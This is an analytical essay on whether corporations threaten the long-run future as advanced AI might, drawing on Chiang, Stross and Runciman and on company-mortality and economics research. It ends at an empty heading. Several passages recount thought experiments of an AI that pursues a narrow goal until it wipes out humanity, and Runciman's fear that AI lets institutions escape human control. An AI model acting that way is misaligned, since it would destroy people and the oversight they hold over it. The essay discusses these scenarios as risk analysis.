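# Do corporations pose a long-run threat comparable to advanced AI?

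## The argument that corporations are less dangerous than AI because they do not last

A corporation is an organisation that can legally own property and make contracts in its own name, and it has no fixed lifespan. Since the 2010s, several writers have compared corporations with artificial intelligence, and some argue that large companies already are the powerful, indifferent artificial agents that people fear AI will become. One reply is that companies must keep offering people something of value, and that few of them outlive a human being. On this view, an advanced AI would have neither limit and so would be much more dangerous.

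"Advanced AI" here means AI systems that match or exceed humans at most intellectual work, including planning and research. "Company" and "firm" mean the same as "corporation".

### The corporation as an artificial person

Suppose three people set up a company to run a bakery. The company has legal personality, so it owns the ovens, rents the shop and employs the bakers itself, and a customer who breaks a tooth on a loaf sues the company rather than its owners. The owners have limited liability. If the bakery fails owing more than it owns, they lose the money they paid for their shares, but creditors cannot normally take their houses. The company also has perpetual succession, so it continues when its members change. If one founder dies and her shares pass to her children, the company keeps its lease, debts and bank account. Even when every original owner, manager and baker has gone, it is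 legally the same company.

Perpetual succession means that a company does not end on a set date or when any one person dies. It can still go bankrupt, its owners can wind it up, or a competitor can buy it and merge it out of existence. The reply builds on the gap between the unlimited life the law allows companies and the much shorter life most of them are said to have.

In *The Handover*, the political theorist David Runciman (2023) traces the further idea that such a thing is an artificial agent to Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by comparing the state to an automaton such as a watch and describing it as an "Artificiall Man", larger and stronger than the natural kind. He also called the state an artificial person, a phrase Runciman explains through the classical *persona*, a mask. An actor speaks, but the audience attributes the words to the character, which gives the character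 a presence in the world that the actor alone would not have. Company law works in much the same way, in that the company owes the money when a manager signs a contract on its behalf.

None of this requires a company to have a mind. A thermostat turns on the heating without knowing what it is doing, and Runciman argues that groups of people, too, can act without thinking or think without acting. He concludes that Hobbes's state was neither a robot nor an early AI. Hobbes never credited the state with an intelligence of its own, and he thought that people were usually stupider in groups than individually. But many people acting together through a fixed mechanism, as they do in a state, can do things that no individual can. Runciman calls this "superagency". Whether a large company thinks can therefore remain an open question, but it is much harder to deny that it acts.

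### Chiang, Stross and Runciman

The claim that corporations are the real runaway machines drew attention at the end of 2017, when two science fiction writers made it within ten days of each other. Ted Chiang's essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, which BuzzFeed published on December 18, began with an example from Elon Musk. Musk had imagined an AI built to pick strawberries that keeps redesigning itself to do the job better. It may eventually work out that the way to maximise its output is to destroy civilisation and cover the Earth with strawberry fields, wiping out humanity as a side effect of a harmless-sounding goal.

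Chiang remarked that most people find this absurd, and asked why so many technologists do not. His answer was that they already know entities that behave this way, because a technology start-up aims above all to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly. He argued that the notion of superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human) is so loose that one could as easily picture a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems nobody else can follow. People in Silicon Valley, he said, pictured "no-holds-barred capitalism" because that was what they knew. The weblog post *Ted Chiang on the similarities between civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley tech companies*, which reprints long passages of the essay, summarizes it as arguing that people should worry less about machines becoming superintelligent and more about the machines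 they have already built, which lack remorse and insight and could destroy the world, and that "we just call them corporations".

Chiang allowed that the fear of AI was probably sincere, but he did not think this showed that the threat was real. As a remedy, he called for "the machines to wake up", in a passage that the blogger Tim Boucher quotes. He meant that corporations should recognise the consequences of what they do, not that computers should become self-aware.

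Charles Stross made a broader claim in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a keynote he gave on December 27, 2017, at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. According to Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017) (an LLC is a limited liability company), Stross regards corporations as "slow AIs" that show what happens when people build a machine to pursue one kind of growth above every moral consideration. Like Chiang, he thinks billionaires are projecting onto computers their fear of the businesses they nominally command. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018) summarized his message as advice not to worry about AI, since "corporations are already the runaway artificial entity with a single goal".

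Chiang used the comparison to diagnose the culture of one industry. Stross used it to forecast, because corporations gave him a few centuries of evidence about how artificial agents with narrow goals behave. He also had a specific mistake in mind, which, according to Stephen Downes's summary of the talk, was to pay for the public web by selling people's attention to advertisers. That was a bad funding decision, but people could in principle reverse it, so it falls well short of the end of civilisation.

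Runciman's version is the longest and differs most from the others. He discusses states alongside corporations and often puts states first. He dates the modern state to the seventeenth century and the modern corporation to the eighteenth and nineteenth, and argues that people can copy both, unlike older bodies such as the Roman Republic. A blueprint that works in Denmark also works in South Korea. He credits these copies with much of the growth in wealth and the doubling of life expectancy over the past two centuries, a change he calls "the First Singularity", after the futurists' term for a coming transformation of human life by machines. He also attributes global wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage to states and corporations, and writes that they will be responsible if the world ends in a nuclear war or because people have used it up.

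Runciman still thinks that people could lose control of AI, and he points out that states and corporations built it. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a review of the book, Blake Smith argues that Runciman treats these two older kinds of artificial agent as both a model for understanding AI and the best means of restraining it. Runciman seems most troubled by the possibility that states and corporations will ally with AI. They have so far been unable to free themselves entirely from the people they are made of, and thinking machines might let them do so.

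Chiang and Stross compare corporations to AI to turn attention away from AI and towards companies, while Runciman uses the comparison to argue that nobody can deal with AI without first putting states and companies in order. The short lives of companies are a stronger objection to Chiang and Stross than to Runciman, because they suggest that companies do not resemble a machine that never stops. Runciman already concedes part of this objection, writing of individual states and corporations that "all must die eventually", though he also notes that the Catholic Church, an older kind of corporate body, has lasted two thousand years.

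### Early forms of the reply

Stross's talk drew an objection within a week. On January 2, 2018, in *Dude you broke the future* (2018), a MetaFilter discussion thread about the talk, a reader doubted that corporations are slow-motion "paperclip maximisers". The phrase comes from a thought experiment much like Musk's strawberry picker, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The reader argued that such a machine has an arbitrary goal unconnected to outside feedback, while a corporation has to adapt because its goals involve dealing with other corporations, the economy and society.

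The argument that corporations are less dangerous because they are short-lived is older than the one about their dependence on other people. It came up around 2012, when some people who were already worried about superintelligent machines were debating whether organisations should count as superintelligences too. Those in favour argued that organisations pursue goals, achieve many of them far better than any individual could, and spend money on computers and researchers to get better still. They concluded that anyone who feared an unfriendly superintelligence should start with the organisations that already existed.

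Opponents replied that companies do not last. They pointed out that New Orleans survived Hurricane Katrina and Hiroshima survived an atomic bomb, while Pan Am and Enron are gone. They put the average life of a modern corporation at 40 to 50 years and cited research suggesting that profit per employee falls as a company grows, because the burden of bureaucracy outweighs the savings of scale. They argued that this leaves two possibilities. If corporations do aim at profit, their fragility shows that they are not very good at getting it. If they do not reliably aim at profit, despite pressure from law, culture and their owners, then they hardly resemble the single-minded AI of the thought experiments.

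Defenders of the comparison rejected the inference. They argued that the most profitable companies did not seem to be failing, since they were making tens of billions of dollars a year, more than any other profit-seeking body in history. Their opponents thought this sum was small beside a world economy of some $70 trillion. The defenders also argued that a corporation's lifespan is irrelevant to its intelligence, and that death matters much less to a company than to a person, because buyers can take over the useful parts and expertise can easily outlast the firm that built it up. The opponents replied that a company that lives longer has more time to earn a reputation, accumulate know-how and recover the cost of long investments, so a really capable profit-seeker would take care to survive.

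The two sides were arguing about capability, and the defenders fairly pointed out that a short-lived agent can be extremely clever. But if the worry is about danger from power held over the long run, a company's lifespan is plainly relevant. The defenders' own observation about the parts is relevant too, because it raises the question of who holds a company's power after it dies.

### What "threat" means

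Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several kinds of harm. The most extreme is human extinction, as in the strawberry example. Another is the permanent loss of human control over the future. People might survive, even in comfort, but their wants and decisions would no longer affect what happened. Runciman's fear that states, corporations and machines will cooperate with one another and disregard humans is of this second kind.

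Some harm is severe but repairable, meaning that humanity can recover and choose again, even if individual victims never do. Examples include a monopoly that overcharges a country for thirty years and a badly funded web. Some of those who rejected the comparison between corporations and AI around 2012 conceded that harmful organisations had killed tens of millions of people. They still thought AI was the more urgent problem because the world knows about dangerous organisations and has many other organisations working against them, whereas a catastrophe from AI could be sudden and impossible to undo.

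In this argument, a long-run threat is a danger of extinction or permanent loss of control, not of repairable harm, however large. Chiang's essay gets some of its force from setting a repairable harm, a start-up's conquest of a market, beside an irreparable one, the end of civilisation.

### The reply as five premises

Nobody appears to be the recognised author of the full reply. Its parts are scattered across comments and asides like those above. Assembled, it has five premises:

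1. Few companies outlive a human being.
2. Companies die because people stop dealing with firms that no longer offer them value.
3. When a company dies, its power disperses.
4. Only lasting power threatens the long-run future.
5. Advanced AI is not bound by these limits.

If all five hold, corporations do not pose a long-run threat comparable to that of advanced AI.

How long corporations last can be measured, but the result depends on what counts as a corporation's death. A merger, for example, ends a company's separate existence but may leave its factories and staff in place. A human lifetime is a natural benchmark because people already live alongside powerful individuals, who lose their personal power when they die, if not before.

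The second premise is that companies fail because customers buy elsewhere, workers leave, and lenders refuse the next loan. If companies mostly died of bad luck, or because their owners found it convenient to merge them, a high death rate would not be evidence that the public has any control over them. The premise also implies that companies that stop being useful to people should keep failing, as long as people remain free to stop dealing with them.

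When a company dies, its money, patents, skilled staff and political connections go elsewhere. If they scatter among many buyers and employers, nobody inherits the company's position, but if one larger rival takes them all, the company's power passes to that rival. The dispersal premise requires that the usual case be closer to scattering.

The premise about lasting power links these facts to the long run, and its role depends on the kind of long-run threat. Permanent loss of control is lasting by definition, so an agent that will disappear, along with its power, could hardly be the one that keeps control forever. Extinction takes only one act, so a defender of the argument must add that no company would cause it before disappearing. The defender must also assume that companies do not leave behind lock-in, a state of affairs that has become very hard or impossible to reverse.

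The AI in the comparison, the strawberry picker, has no natural lifespan. It needs no customers, so nobody can stop it by taking their business elsewhere, and by the end of the story it has no rivals who could divide up its power. The fifth premise is that advanced AI would be more like the strawberry picker than like a bakery in these respects. The contrast is clearest when the AI acts on its own behalf, and less clear when it works inside a company or manages one.

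The argument concludes only that one reason for reassurance applies to companies and not to AI. Showing that AI will cause a catastrophe would require a separate argument about what such systems would aim at and be able to do. The five premises also do not show that companies are harmless, because they do not cover harm that is severe but repairable. And the reasoning applies only to individual companies, while Runciman's worry is about the corporate form, which people can copy indefinitely and which can stay dominant while every company that uses it comes and goes. To answer him, a defender of the reply would have to show that turnover among companies also limits their collective power.

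## What it means for a company to die, and how often it happens

The reply's first premise is that few companies outlive a human being. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) measured how long companies last when their shares trade on a stock exchange. They used Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts. Their data for 1950 to 2009 covered 28,853 companies, mostly North American, plus some foreign ones whose shares trade in the United States. They excluded 2,292 that never reported any sales, leaving 26,561.

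This study dates a company's birth to the first year it reports sales to the database, and its death to the year it stops. If a company stops reporting for a few years and then resumes, the study counts one life rather than two. A family brewery that sells shares to the public after forty years in business therefore starts at age zero. If a private investor later buys all the shares, the study counts the brewery as dead even though it is still in business.

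These definitions leave out the years before a company lists on a stock exchange and the years after it leaves. Including the years before listing would not change the results much. *Birth, Death, and Wealth Creation* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2023), a Morgan Stanley report, gives the median age of US companies when they first sold shares to the public as 7.9 years between 1976 and 2000 and 9.5 years after that. Less is known about what happens to companies after they leave the exchange.

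### A death rate that does not depend on age

Daepp and colleagues found little sign that a listed company's age affects its chance of dying. In every industry they examined, a company that had been listed for forty years was about as likely to disappear in the following year as one that had been listed for five. The main exception was that fewer companies than expected died in their first few years after listing, perhaps because they had just raised money by selling shares. These results gave little support to researchers' earlier suggestions that young firms may be fragile because they lack experience and loyal customers, and old ones because they have piled up rules or become very good at something people no longer want.

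The yearly chance of dying is the hazard rate, written λ (the Greek letter lambda). Suppose that 1,000 companies join the stock market together and a tenth of the survivors die each year. The first year removes 100 and leaves 900, the second removes 90 and leaves 810, and so on. The deaths become fewer only because there are fewer companies left to die. If deaths happen continuously rather than once a year, the share still alive after t years is

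S(t) = exp(−λt)

where exp is the exponential function. The half-life is the time at which S(t) equals one half, and solving for t gives

half-life = ln 2 / λ

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. At λ = 0.1 the half-life is therefore just under seven years. After seven more years a quarter of the companies remain, and after another seven an eighth. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and an atom that has lasted a long time is no closer to decaying than a new one.

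### Half-lives from seven to twelve years

Almost 6,900 of the companies in the data were either already reporting in 1950 or still reporting in 2009, so the researchers knew only the minimum time that each had lasted. These cases, which statisticians call censored, make λ harder to estimate.

Daepp and colleagues first excluded these companies and looked only at those that both entered and left during the period. This gave a hazard rate of about 0.099 and a half-life of 7.0 years, which is too short because the excluded companies are disproportionately long-lived. For example, half of the companies that entered in 1975 had left after almost twelve years, but excluding those still alive in 2009 shortens that time by more than two years.

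The researchers then put the censored companies back. If the hazard rate is constant, its best estimate is the number of deaths divided by the total years all the companies spent in the data. A company still alive in 2009 adds its years to the total without adding a death. This gave a hazard rate of λ = 0.058 per year and a half-life of 11.9 years.

A third method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, does not require a constant hazard rate. For each year of age, it takes the share of companies reaching that age that got through the year, and it multiplies these shares together. If 95% of companies get through their first year and 90% of those get through their second, 85.5% survive both. Daepp and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the results, in which the share of companies dead by age t is

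M(t) = 0.925 × (1 − exp(−0.074t))

This gave a half-life of 10.5 years. A closely related method, the Nelson–Aalen estimator, gave 10.8.

Mauboussin and Callahan also found that an exponential curve fits company lifespans very well, with a half-life of about ten years. They used records of nearly 23,000 US companies going back to 1926. They report that mergers removed an average of 4.6% of listed companies a year between 1976 and 2022 and accounted for 58% of all departures. These figures imply that about 8% of listed companies left each year, which is within the range that Daepp and colleagues found.

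### How many companies reach eighty

The premise is about unusually long-lived companies, while half-lives describe typical ones. Life expectancy in the United States was about 80 years in 2010, so a natural test is the share of companies that survive for 80 years after they list. The estimates above imply very different shares.

| Assumption | Half-life | Share alive after 80 years |
|---|---|---|
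| Constant hazard, λ = 0.1 (censored companies left out) | about 7 years | about 0.03% |
| Constant hazard, λ = 0.058 (censored companies included) | 11.9 years | about 1% |
| Fitted Kaplan–Meier curve, extended to 80 years | 10.5 years | nearly 8% |

The first two rows differ because small differences in a yearly rate compound. Eighty years is more than eleven half-lives at λ = 0.1 but fewer than seven at λ = 0.058.

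The third row is high for another reason. As t grows, the exponential term in the fitted curve shrinks toward zero and M(t) levels off at 0.925, which implies that 7.5% of companies never die. Daepp and colleagues included this constant to allow for firms that were still alive when the data ended, not because they had observed immortal companies. When they used only the years from 1975 to 2009, the constant fell to 0.765, which would make more than 23% of companies immortal. The share rises because the record is shorter, so the 7.5% is not a reliable forecast. The researchers do, however, take the need for such a constant as a hint that more companies live to a great age than a steady hazard rate would allow.

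Sixty years of data are not enough to tell which row is right. At 30 years, the constant hazard of 0.058 and the Kaplan–Meier curve both leave about 17.5% of companies alive, and the two differ only later, when few companies remain. Only 160 companies reported sales in all sixty years, and none could have been followed for eighty. The early records also probably leave out many firms that disappeared, since the database shows almost no company deaths in its first twenty years. When Daepp and colleagues repeated their analysis without those years, the half-lives changed by less than two years, but the oldest companies in the data all come from that period.

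The ages of companies alive today provide a rough check on these half-lives. Mauboussin and Callahan estimate that about 5% of the companies listed in the United States at the start of 2023 had been listed for more than 50 years. If companies had always joined the market at a steady rate and died at a constant annual rate λ, this share would be exp(−50λ), which is 5.5% at λ = 0.058 and 0.7% at λ = 0.1. But the number of companies going public each year fell by more than half after 2000, which raises the proportion of old ones. Even so, the shortest half-life seems implausible.

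Daepp and colleagues met the same difficulty when they applied λ = 0.1 to longer periods. At that rate, about 4,500 of 100 million companies would last a century and none would last two. They acknowledged that this may conflict with the existence of centuries-old companies in Japan and Europe. The conflict may be partly because the hazard rate is not constant outside the stock market. In *The risk of death in newborn businesses during the first years*, Prieto, Sarabia and Calderín-Ojeda (2020) found that the failure rate of new American firms generally declines with age over their first five years. Many firms that reach a stock exchange have already survived that period.

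The decline may continue for decades. Nachtrieb (2026), in *Equations of Motion for an Economy*, reports that the exit rate in US Census data falls roughly in proportion to firm age to the power −0.3. If that continued, an 80-year-old firm would be about half as likely to close in a given year as a 10-year-old one. He explains the pattern by supposing that many firms barely break even, so their cash rises and falls at random until it runs out, and that a firm with several branches dies only when the last one closes. The paper is a single-author preprint and its fit covers only the first 30 years of a firm's life, so applying it to very old firms also requires extrapolation. But a falling exit rate would produce many more very old companies than a constant rate with the same early losses.

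### Whether companies are dying younger

Even if companies of all ages face the same risk of dying, that risk could change from one decade to the next. In *Die Another Day*, a report for the Boston Consulting Group, Reeves and Pueschel studied about 35,000 companies listed in the United States. They estimate that the risk of disappearing within five years rose from 5% to 32% over half a century. They argue that Daepp and colleagues missed this rise because they pooled companies from different periods.

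The 32% figure is consistent with the other study, since it implies a hazard rate of about 0.077. The comparison with the past is much weaker. Reeves and Pueschel also used Compustat, and they note that it recorded no exits in the first 15 years of their study. A database that records so few early deaths will show mortality rising even if the true rate was constant. They also describe the 32% as a chance of "failing", although they count every merger as an exit.

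Mauboussin and Callahan found that the share of companies surviving five and seven years after going public fell from the 1970s to the 1990s but recovered in the 2000s and 2010s. They estimate that the average age of listed companies rose from 12 years in 1996 to nearly 20 in 2022, partly because so few small, young companies now go public. These findings give little reason to think that companies' lives will get shorter.

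### Most deaths are not failures

Daepp and colleagues also recorded why companies left the data:

| Cause | Share of deaths |
|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 4.5% |
| Liquidation | 3.5% |
| Merger with or purchase by another company | 45.1% |
| Privatisation | 2.8% |
| Unlisted | 15.2% |
| Other | 28.0% |

A few rarer causes make up the rest. Bankruptcy and liquidation, which most people would recognise as a company failing, account for only 8% of deaths. Daepp and colleagues say that a death in their data need not mean the company failed.

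If only bankruptcies and liquidations count as deaths, the answer changes, and most companies would outlive a human being. If the overall hazard rate is 0.074 and 8% of deaths are of these two kinds, the yearly risk of such a death is 0.08 × 0.074, or about 0.0059. The share of companies that would avoid both for 80 years is then exp(−0.0059 × 80), or about 62%.

That figure is an upper bound at this death rate, because the unexplained "other" and "unlisted" exits make up 43.2% of the total. If all of them were failures, the share surviving would fall to about 5%. Mauboussin and Callahan classify 39% of departures between 1976 and 2022 as delistings "for cause", meaning the company went bankrupt or broke the exchange's rules. Applying their proportion to the same hazard rate gives a surviving share of about 10%. This may understate survival, since a company can break the rules by letting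 its share price stay below a dollar, and it may carry on trading elsewhere.

The calculation also treats the causes as independent, which assumes that the companies that merged would otherwise have gone bankrupt at the same rate as everyone else. Some would have done much better. Instagram had about a dozen employees, no revenue and excellent prospects when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. But Mauboussin and Callahan point out that declining companies also look for stronger partners, and that ten American airlines in 2001 have since merged into four. If mergers often rescue companies from bankruptcy, counting only bankruptcies understates how many companies fail.

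Even bankruptcy does not always end a company. The oil company Texaco was under bankruptcy protection in 1987 and later thrived. Whether a company has died therefore depends on what has to survive: the legal person, an independent management, or the business itself.

### The case of Kongo Gumi

A company can die in one sense and survive in another, as did Kongo Gumi, a Japanese builder of Buddhist temples that traces its history to 578. According to *The End of a 1,400-Year-Old Business* (2007), forty members of the founding family had led it. The family did not always choose the eldest son as leader, and when there were no sons, a son-in-law took the family name so that it could continue. In the 1980s the company borrowed heavily to buy property, which then lost much of its value. Donations to temples declined, and from 1998 demand for new buildings dropped sharply. In January 2006 Takamatsu,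 a large construction company, acquired Kongo Gumi's assets and absorbed it into a subsidiary.

Daepp and colleagues mention Kongo Gumi as a company that finally died in 2006. A takeover did end its 1,428 years as an independent family business that year, but it had been a corporation only since 1955, when the family incorporated it. The old legal entity kept the property side under another name and went bankrupt a few months after the takeover. The temple-building business survives, and the magazine Works That Work describes it as still building and repairing temples with techniques handed down from its founder.

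Kongo Gumi, the world's oldest company, lasted either 51 years or more than fourteen centuries, depending on how death is defined, and on one view it has not died. For the argument about power, independence seems the most useful test of survival, since a subsidiary has to do what its parent decides. A very old company also need not be very powerful, as Kongo Gumi's revenue in 2004 was $67.6 million.

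### The largest companies live much longer

The premise matters most for the largest companies, because a typical listed company is small and nobody fears that it will take control of the future. The economist Alfred Marshall once compared firms to the trees of a forest, which all eventually succumb to age. By 1910 he had changed his mind about the largest firms, writing that they "often stagnate, but do not readily die".

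The business historian Leslie Hannah (1999), in *Marshall's "Trees" and the Global "Forest"*, listed the world's 100 largest mining and manufacturing companies in 1912, by stock market value, and followed each of them to 1995. Starting from the 1912 list was important because someone who starts with today's famous old companies will conclude that large companies last, overlooking forgotten ones that did not, such as Central Leather and Hohenlohe Iron and Steel.

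Of the hundred giants of 1912, 52 were still independent companies 83 years later. Most of the others had disappeared through takeovers. The first quarter took 33 years to disappear, and Hannah put the half-life at about 80 years. That implies a hazard rate of a little under 0.01 per year, roughly a tenth of the usual rate for listed companies. At the rate of 0.074 in the Kaplan–Meier fit, the expected number of survivors after 83 years would have been less than one.

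Hannah's rules for deciding what counts as the same company were fairly generous. He treats Bayer as one continuous company, although it was part of the chemical combine IG Farben for about two decades and became independent again only when the Allies broke the combine up. Because of break-ups like this, more of the 1912 giants existed in 1950 than in 1945. He also counts American Can as a survivor, although it had left can-making for financial services and become Travelers Group. But he counts the biscuit maker Nabisco as gone, even though its parent company was considering making it independent again. Reclassifying a few companies would not close a gap between 52 survivors and fewer than one.

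A more serious limitation is that these companies were already well established in 1912. They were 32 years old on average and had survived a wave of mergers and failures at the turn of the century. Hannah thought a list from ten years earlier would have shown a faster decline. He also covered only mining and manufacturing, so his results may not apply to banks or software companies. But the comparison with AI is about companies that are already dominant, and counting from their founding instead of from 1912 adds an average of 32 years to their ages.

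Size seems to be a large part of the explanation. English companies of the 1880s had a half-life of about seven years, much like listed American companies a century later. The giants of 1912 were about 275 times as large on average, and their half-life was about twelve times as long. Daepp and colleagues likewise found that companies that were larger when they joined the stock market tended to last longer. Reeves and Pueschel report that the risk has risen even for the largest firms, though their comparison with the 1960s has the weakness described above. According to figures Hannah cites, 39% of the 500 largest American companies in the mid-1990s were more than a century old.

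The first premise is therefore true of the typical listed company, if a merger counts as death, but false for about half of the industrial giants. A defender of the reply can instead argue that even companies that survive do not stay on top. Hannah's figures give this some support. Only 19 of the hundred were still among the world's hundred largest industrial companies in 1995, while another 33 had survived but dropped off the list.

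Those 33 are the reason to count death separately from turnover in a ranking or a stock index such as the S&P 500, which tracks 500 of the largest listed American companies. A company can drop out of an index because it has shrunk, or because others have grown faster, and still be in business. U.S. Steel was the largest company on Hannah's list and employed 221,025 people in 1912. In 1995 it was still in business as part of USX Marathon, but it was worth about a tenth of what it would have been had it kept pace with the American stock market. By the same measure, the median company on the list ended at 40% of its 1912 size, with each company that disappeared counted at its value when it disappeared.

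So decline was more common than death, and it may matter more for the question of power. But it was far from universal. The three largest industrial companies in the world in 1995, Shell, General Electric and Exxon, had all been among the seven largest in 1912.

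## Why companies must offer value, and to whom

Most of the industrial giants of 1912 that survived also shrank, possibly because, as the reply's second premise holds, people stop dealing with firms that no longer give them anything worth having. The steady hazard rate of listed companies cannot confirm this explanation, because bad luck could produce the same rate as better rivals continually displacing firms of every age.

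### Leaving and complaining

A bakery depends on several groups that can leave it. Customers who find a better loaf across the road stop coming in. Bakers who can earn more elsewhere quit, and the bank can refuse to renew the loan that paid for the ovens. A shareholder who sells her shares takes no money out of the company, but heavy selling lowers the share price. This makes it harder for the company to raise money and cheaper for an outsider to buy control and replace the managers.

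The economist Albert Hirschman called this response "exit" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The alternative, "voice", means staying and trying to change the organisation, for example by complaining to a manager, joining a union or voting at a shareholders' meeting. Voice is slower and takes more effort, but it gives managers more information. A manager who sees only falling sales may not know what went wrong.

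Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though trucks competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service, and were likely to complain loudest, had switched to trucks, and public money covered the lost revenue. He added that exit achieves little when people swap one bad supplier for another, since each firm replaces the unhappy customers it loses with its rivals'.

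Exit is most dangerous to a company when somebody offers something much better. In *Creative Destruction*, a chapter from his book on capitalism and socialism, the economist Joseph Schumpeter (1950) argued that competition from new products, technologies and forms of organisation matters far more than price competition between similar firms. Creative destruction was his term for the process in which these innovations keep breaking up the existing structure of the economy and building another. Small shops in a neighbourhood may quietly agree to keep prices high, and another shop of the same kind may even push prices up, because each shop must then earn its living from fewer customers. In Schumpeter's account, the department store or the supermarket eventually destroys this arrangement.

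Schumpeter added that this competition "disciplines before it attacks". A manager with no current rivals still has to worry about future ones. If that is right, company deaths understate customers' control over companies, because many firms survive by improving in time. But he claimed this only for many cases, and only in the long run. He wanted people to judge capitalism over decades or centuries, so a company that overcharges everyone for thirty years would not contradict his theory.

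### The participation constraint

CORE Econ's *The importance of options outside of the game*, part of a free economics textbook, defines an outside option as what someone gets from their next-best alternative. Everyone in a deal must receive at least their outside option, or they will not take part. Economists call this condition the participation constraint, and it sets the minimum a company must offer.

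Suppose a product is worth v to a buyer, costs the firm c to make and sells at price p, and the buyer's outside option is worth u. The buyer gains v − p and the firm gains p − c. If the firm's own alternative is to make nothing and earn nothing, both will agree to the sale when

c ≤ p ≤ v − u

If a product is worth 10 to the buyer and costs 6 to make, the buyer and the firm each gain 2 at a price of 8. The table shows how that result changes if the sale harms other people, or if the firm charges the highest price the buyer will accept.

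| Case | Price | Buyer | Firm | Bystanders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm to anyone else | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Bystanders lose 5 | 8 | 2 | 2 | −5 | −1 |
| Buyer's outside option is worth 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| A merger removes that option | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The first row describes much ordinary business and is the best case for the premise. A supermarket chain has to satisfy the constraint for millions of customers every week, and for every cashier and supplier. Many of them will do much better than the minimum. A shop that charges everyone the same price cannot take the whole gain from each buyer, so someone who would have paid 15 for the product pays 8 like everyone else.

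There is also evidence that markets remove less efficient firms. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately. Earlier researchers had mostly measured productivity by revenue, which mixes the two. If one bakery makes 120 loaves per worker and sells them at $4, and another makes 96 and sells them at $5, both take in $480 per worker, although the first is 25% more productive.

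Foster and colleagues found that producers with higher physical productivity tend to charge less, as the first bakery does. Revenue figures therefore partly hid their advantage, and earlier studies had understated how much both efficiency and strong demand help a producer survive. This supports the premise better than death rates do, because it connects survival to something the firm does. But strong demand will keep a firm in business whether it exists because the bread is good or because the next bakery is forty miles away.

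### Harm to people outside the deal

In the second row of the table, the company earns as much as it would if it harmed nobody, and no one who deals with it has a reason to leave. The sale makes the world worse off by 1, but the people it harms are not the company's customers, workers or lenders, so they have no money or labor to withdraw from it.

Kellogg, Idaho, had a company of this kind. According to The Spokesman-Review, the Bunker Hill mine and a smelter operated there for nearly a century. In the 1970s, after a fire in the building that filtered the smelter's fumes, tests found extremely high levels of lead in local children's blood. The US Environmental Protection Agency attributes the valley's contaminated soil and water to more than 100 years of mining, milling and smelting. Manufacturers elsewhere got the lead and zinc they paid for, but the children of Kellogg had no part in that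 trade.

The gap matters more for long-run threats than the example of a single polluted valley suggests. If a product slightly raised the chance of human extinction, the people at risk would include everyone who might be born later, who cannot boycott anything. Even a buyer who knew about the danger would have little reason to refuse the product, because one refusal would barely reduce the risk. A company has a commercial reason not to kill its own customers and workers quickly, but the participation constraint gives it no similar reason to avoid a small risk spread across all of humanity.

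### The value of an alternative

People who do deal with a company have only as much protection as their alternatives give them. CORE Econ illustrates this with a model of the Kellogg smelter that uses invented numbers. Cleaner technology costs money, so the company makes more profit when it emits more, but the worker's quality of life is lower. With very high emissions, the company makes $210 million and the worker's quality of life is 10. With high emissions, the figures are $169 million and 51, and with moderate emissions they are $110 million and 110.

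The worker could have a quality of life of 50 in another town. The company therefore chooses high emissions rather than very high ones, which would drive its workforce away. The worker stays and ends up one point better off than if he had left. In CORE Econ's *Changing the rules*, the quality of life the same worker would have if he left rises to 80, and the company has to clean up until he gets 81 by staying, which cuts its profits to 139. The company cleans up only because the worker's alternatives have improved. The textbook suggests that this improvement might come from cleaner employers nearby, but also from free training or higher unemployment benefits, which a government would have to provide.

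But companies can also weaken or remove people's alternatives. CORE Econ gives the example of two employers in neighbouring towns that coordinate to pay their workers less, which makes each a worse alternative to the other. In the merger shown in the last row of the table, a buyer with an alternative worth 1 will pay at most 9, but the price can rise to 10 once the firm buys that alternative. Mergers made up 45% of the company deaths that Daepp and colleagues recorded, so one of the most common ways for a company to die may leave its customers with fewer alternatives.

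This is market power, a firm's ability to keep prices above cost, or wages below the value of what workers produce, without losing customers or workers to competitors. In the example, it only moves money from the buyer to the firm, and the total stays at 4. Real monopolies usually also destroy some value. At a price of 10, someone who values the product at 7 won't buy it, even though it costs only 6 to make.

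### Deception, addiction, force and subsidy

The formula assumes that buyers know what they are getting. Suppose they think a product is worth 10 when it is worth 4. At a price of 8, they lose 4 and the firm gains 2, for a total of −2. Buyers may leave once they find out, so it is hard to profit from their mistake when selling bread, which they can taste, but much easier when the product's harm takes thirty years to appear.

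Addiction worsens the user's outside option. In an extreme case, going without a drug for a day feels as bad as losing 8, and taking it only prevents that feeling. The user will pay up to 8 for a dose just to feel as they would if they had never started. If the dose costs 6 to make and sells for 8, the firm gains 2 and the user loses 8 compared with never having started, for a total of −6. The sale still satisfies the participation constraint every day, because the user's alternative is now withdrawal.

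Force has a similar effect. Around 1900 the Abir company collected rubber in the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his own, and its armed guards took hostages to make villagers bring in the rubber. Villagers were better off complying than refusing, but only because the company had made refusal so terrible. The participation constraint applies to people who deal freely with a firm, so it did not protect the villagers. Leopold's state gave the company its concession and much of its power to use force.

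Government money can also keep a company in business. Suppose buyers value a product at 5, it costs 6 to make, and the government pays the firm 2 for each one sold. At a price of 5, the firm gains 1, the buyer gains nothing and taxpayers lose 2. Rescues are harder to judge. The US Treasury put about $50 billion into General Motors during the 2008–2009 financial crisis and later recovered about $39 billion. That does not prove that the company had stopped being useful, and Schumpeter himself thought that crises could destroy firms that would otherwise have remained useful. But when a government may support a company, losing customers no longer reliably puts it out of business.

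### The case of tobacco

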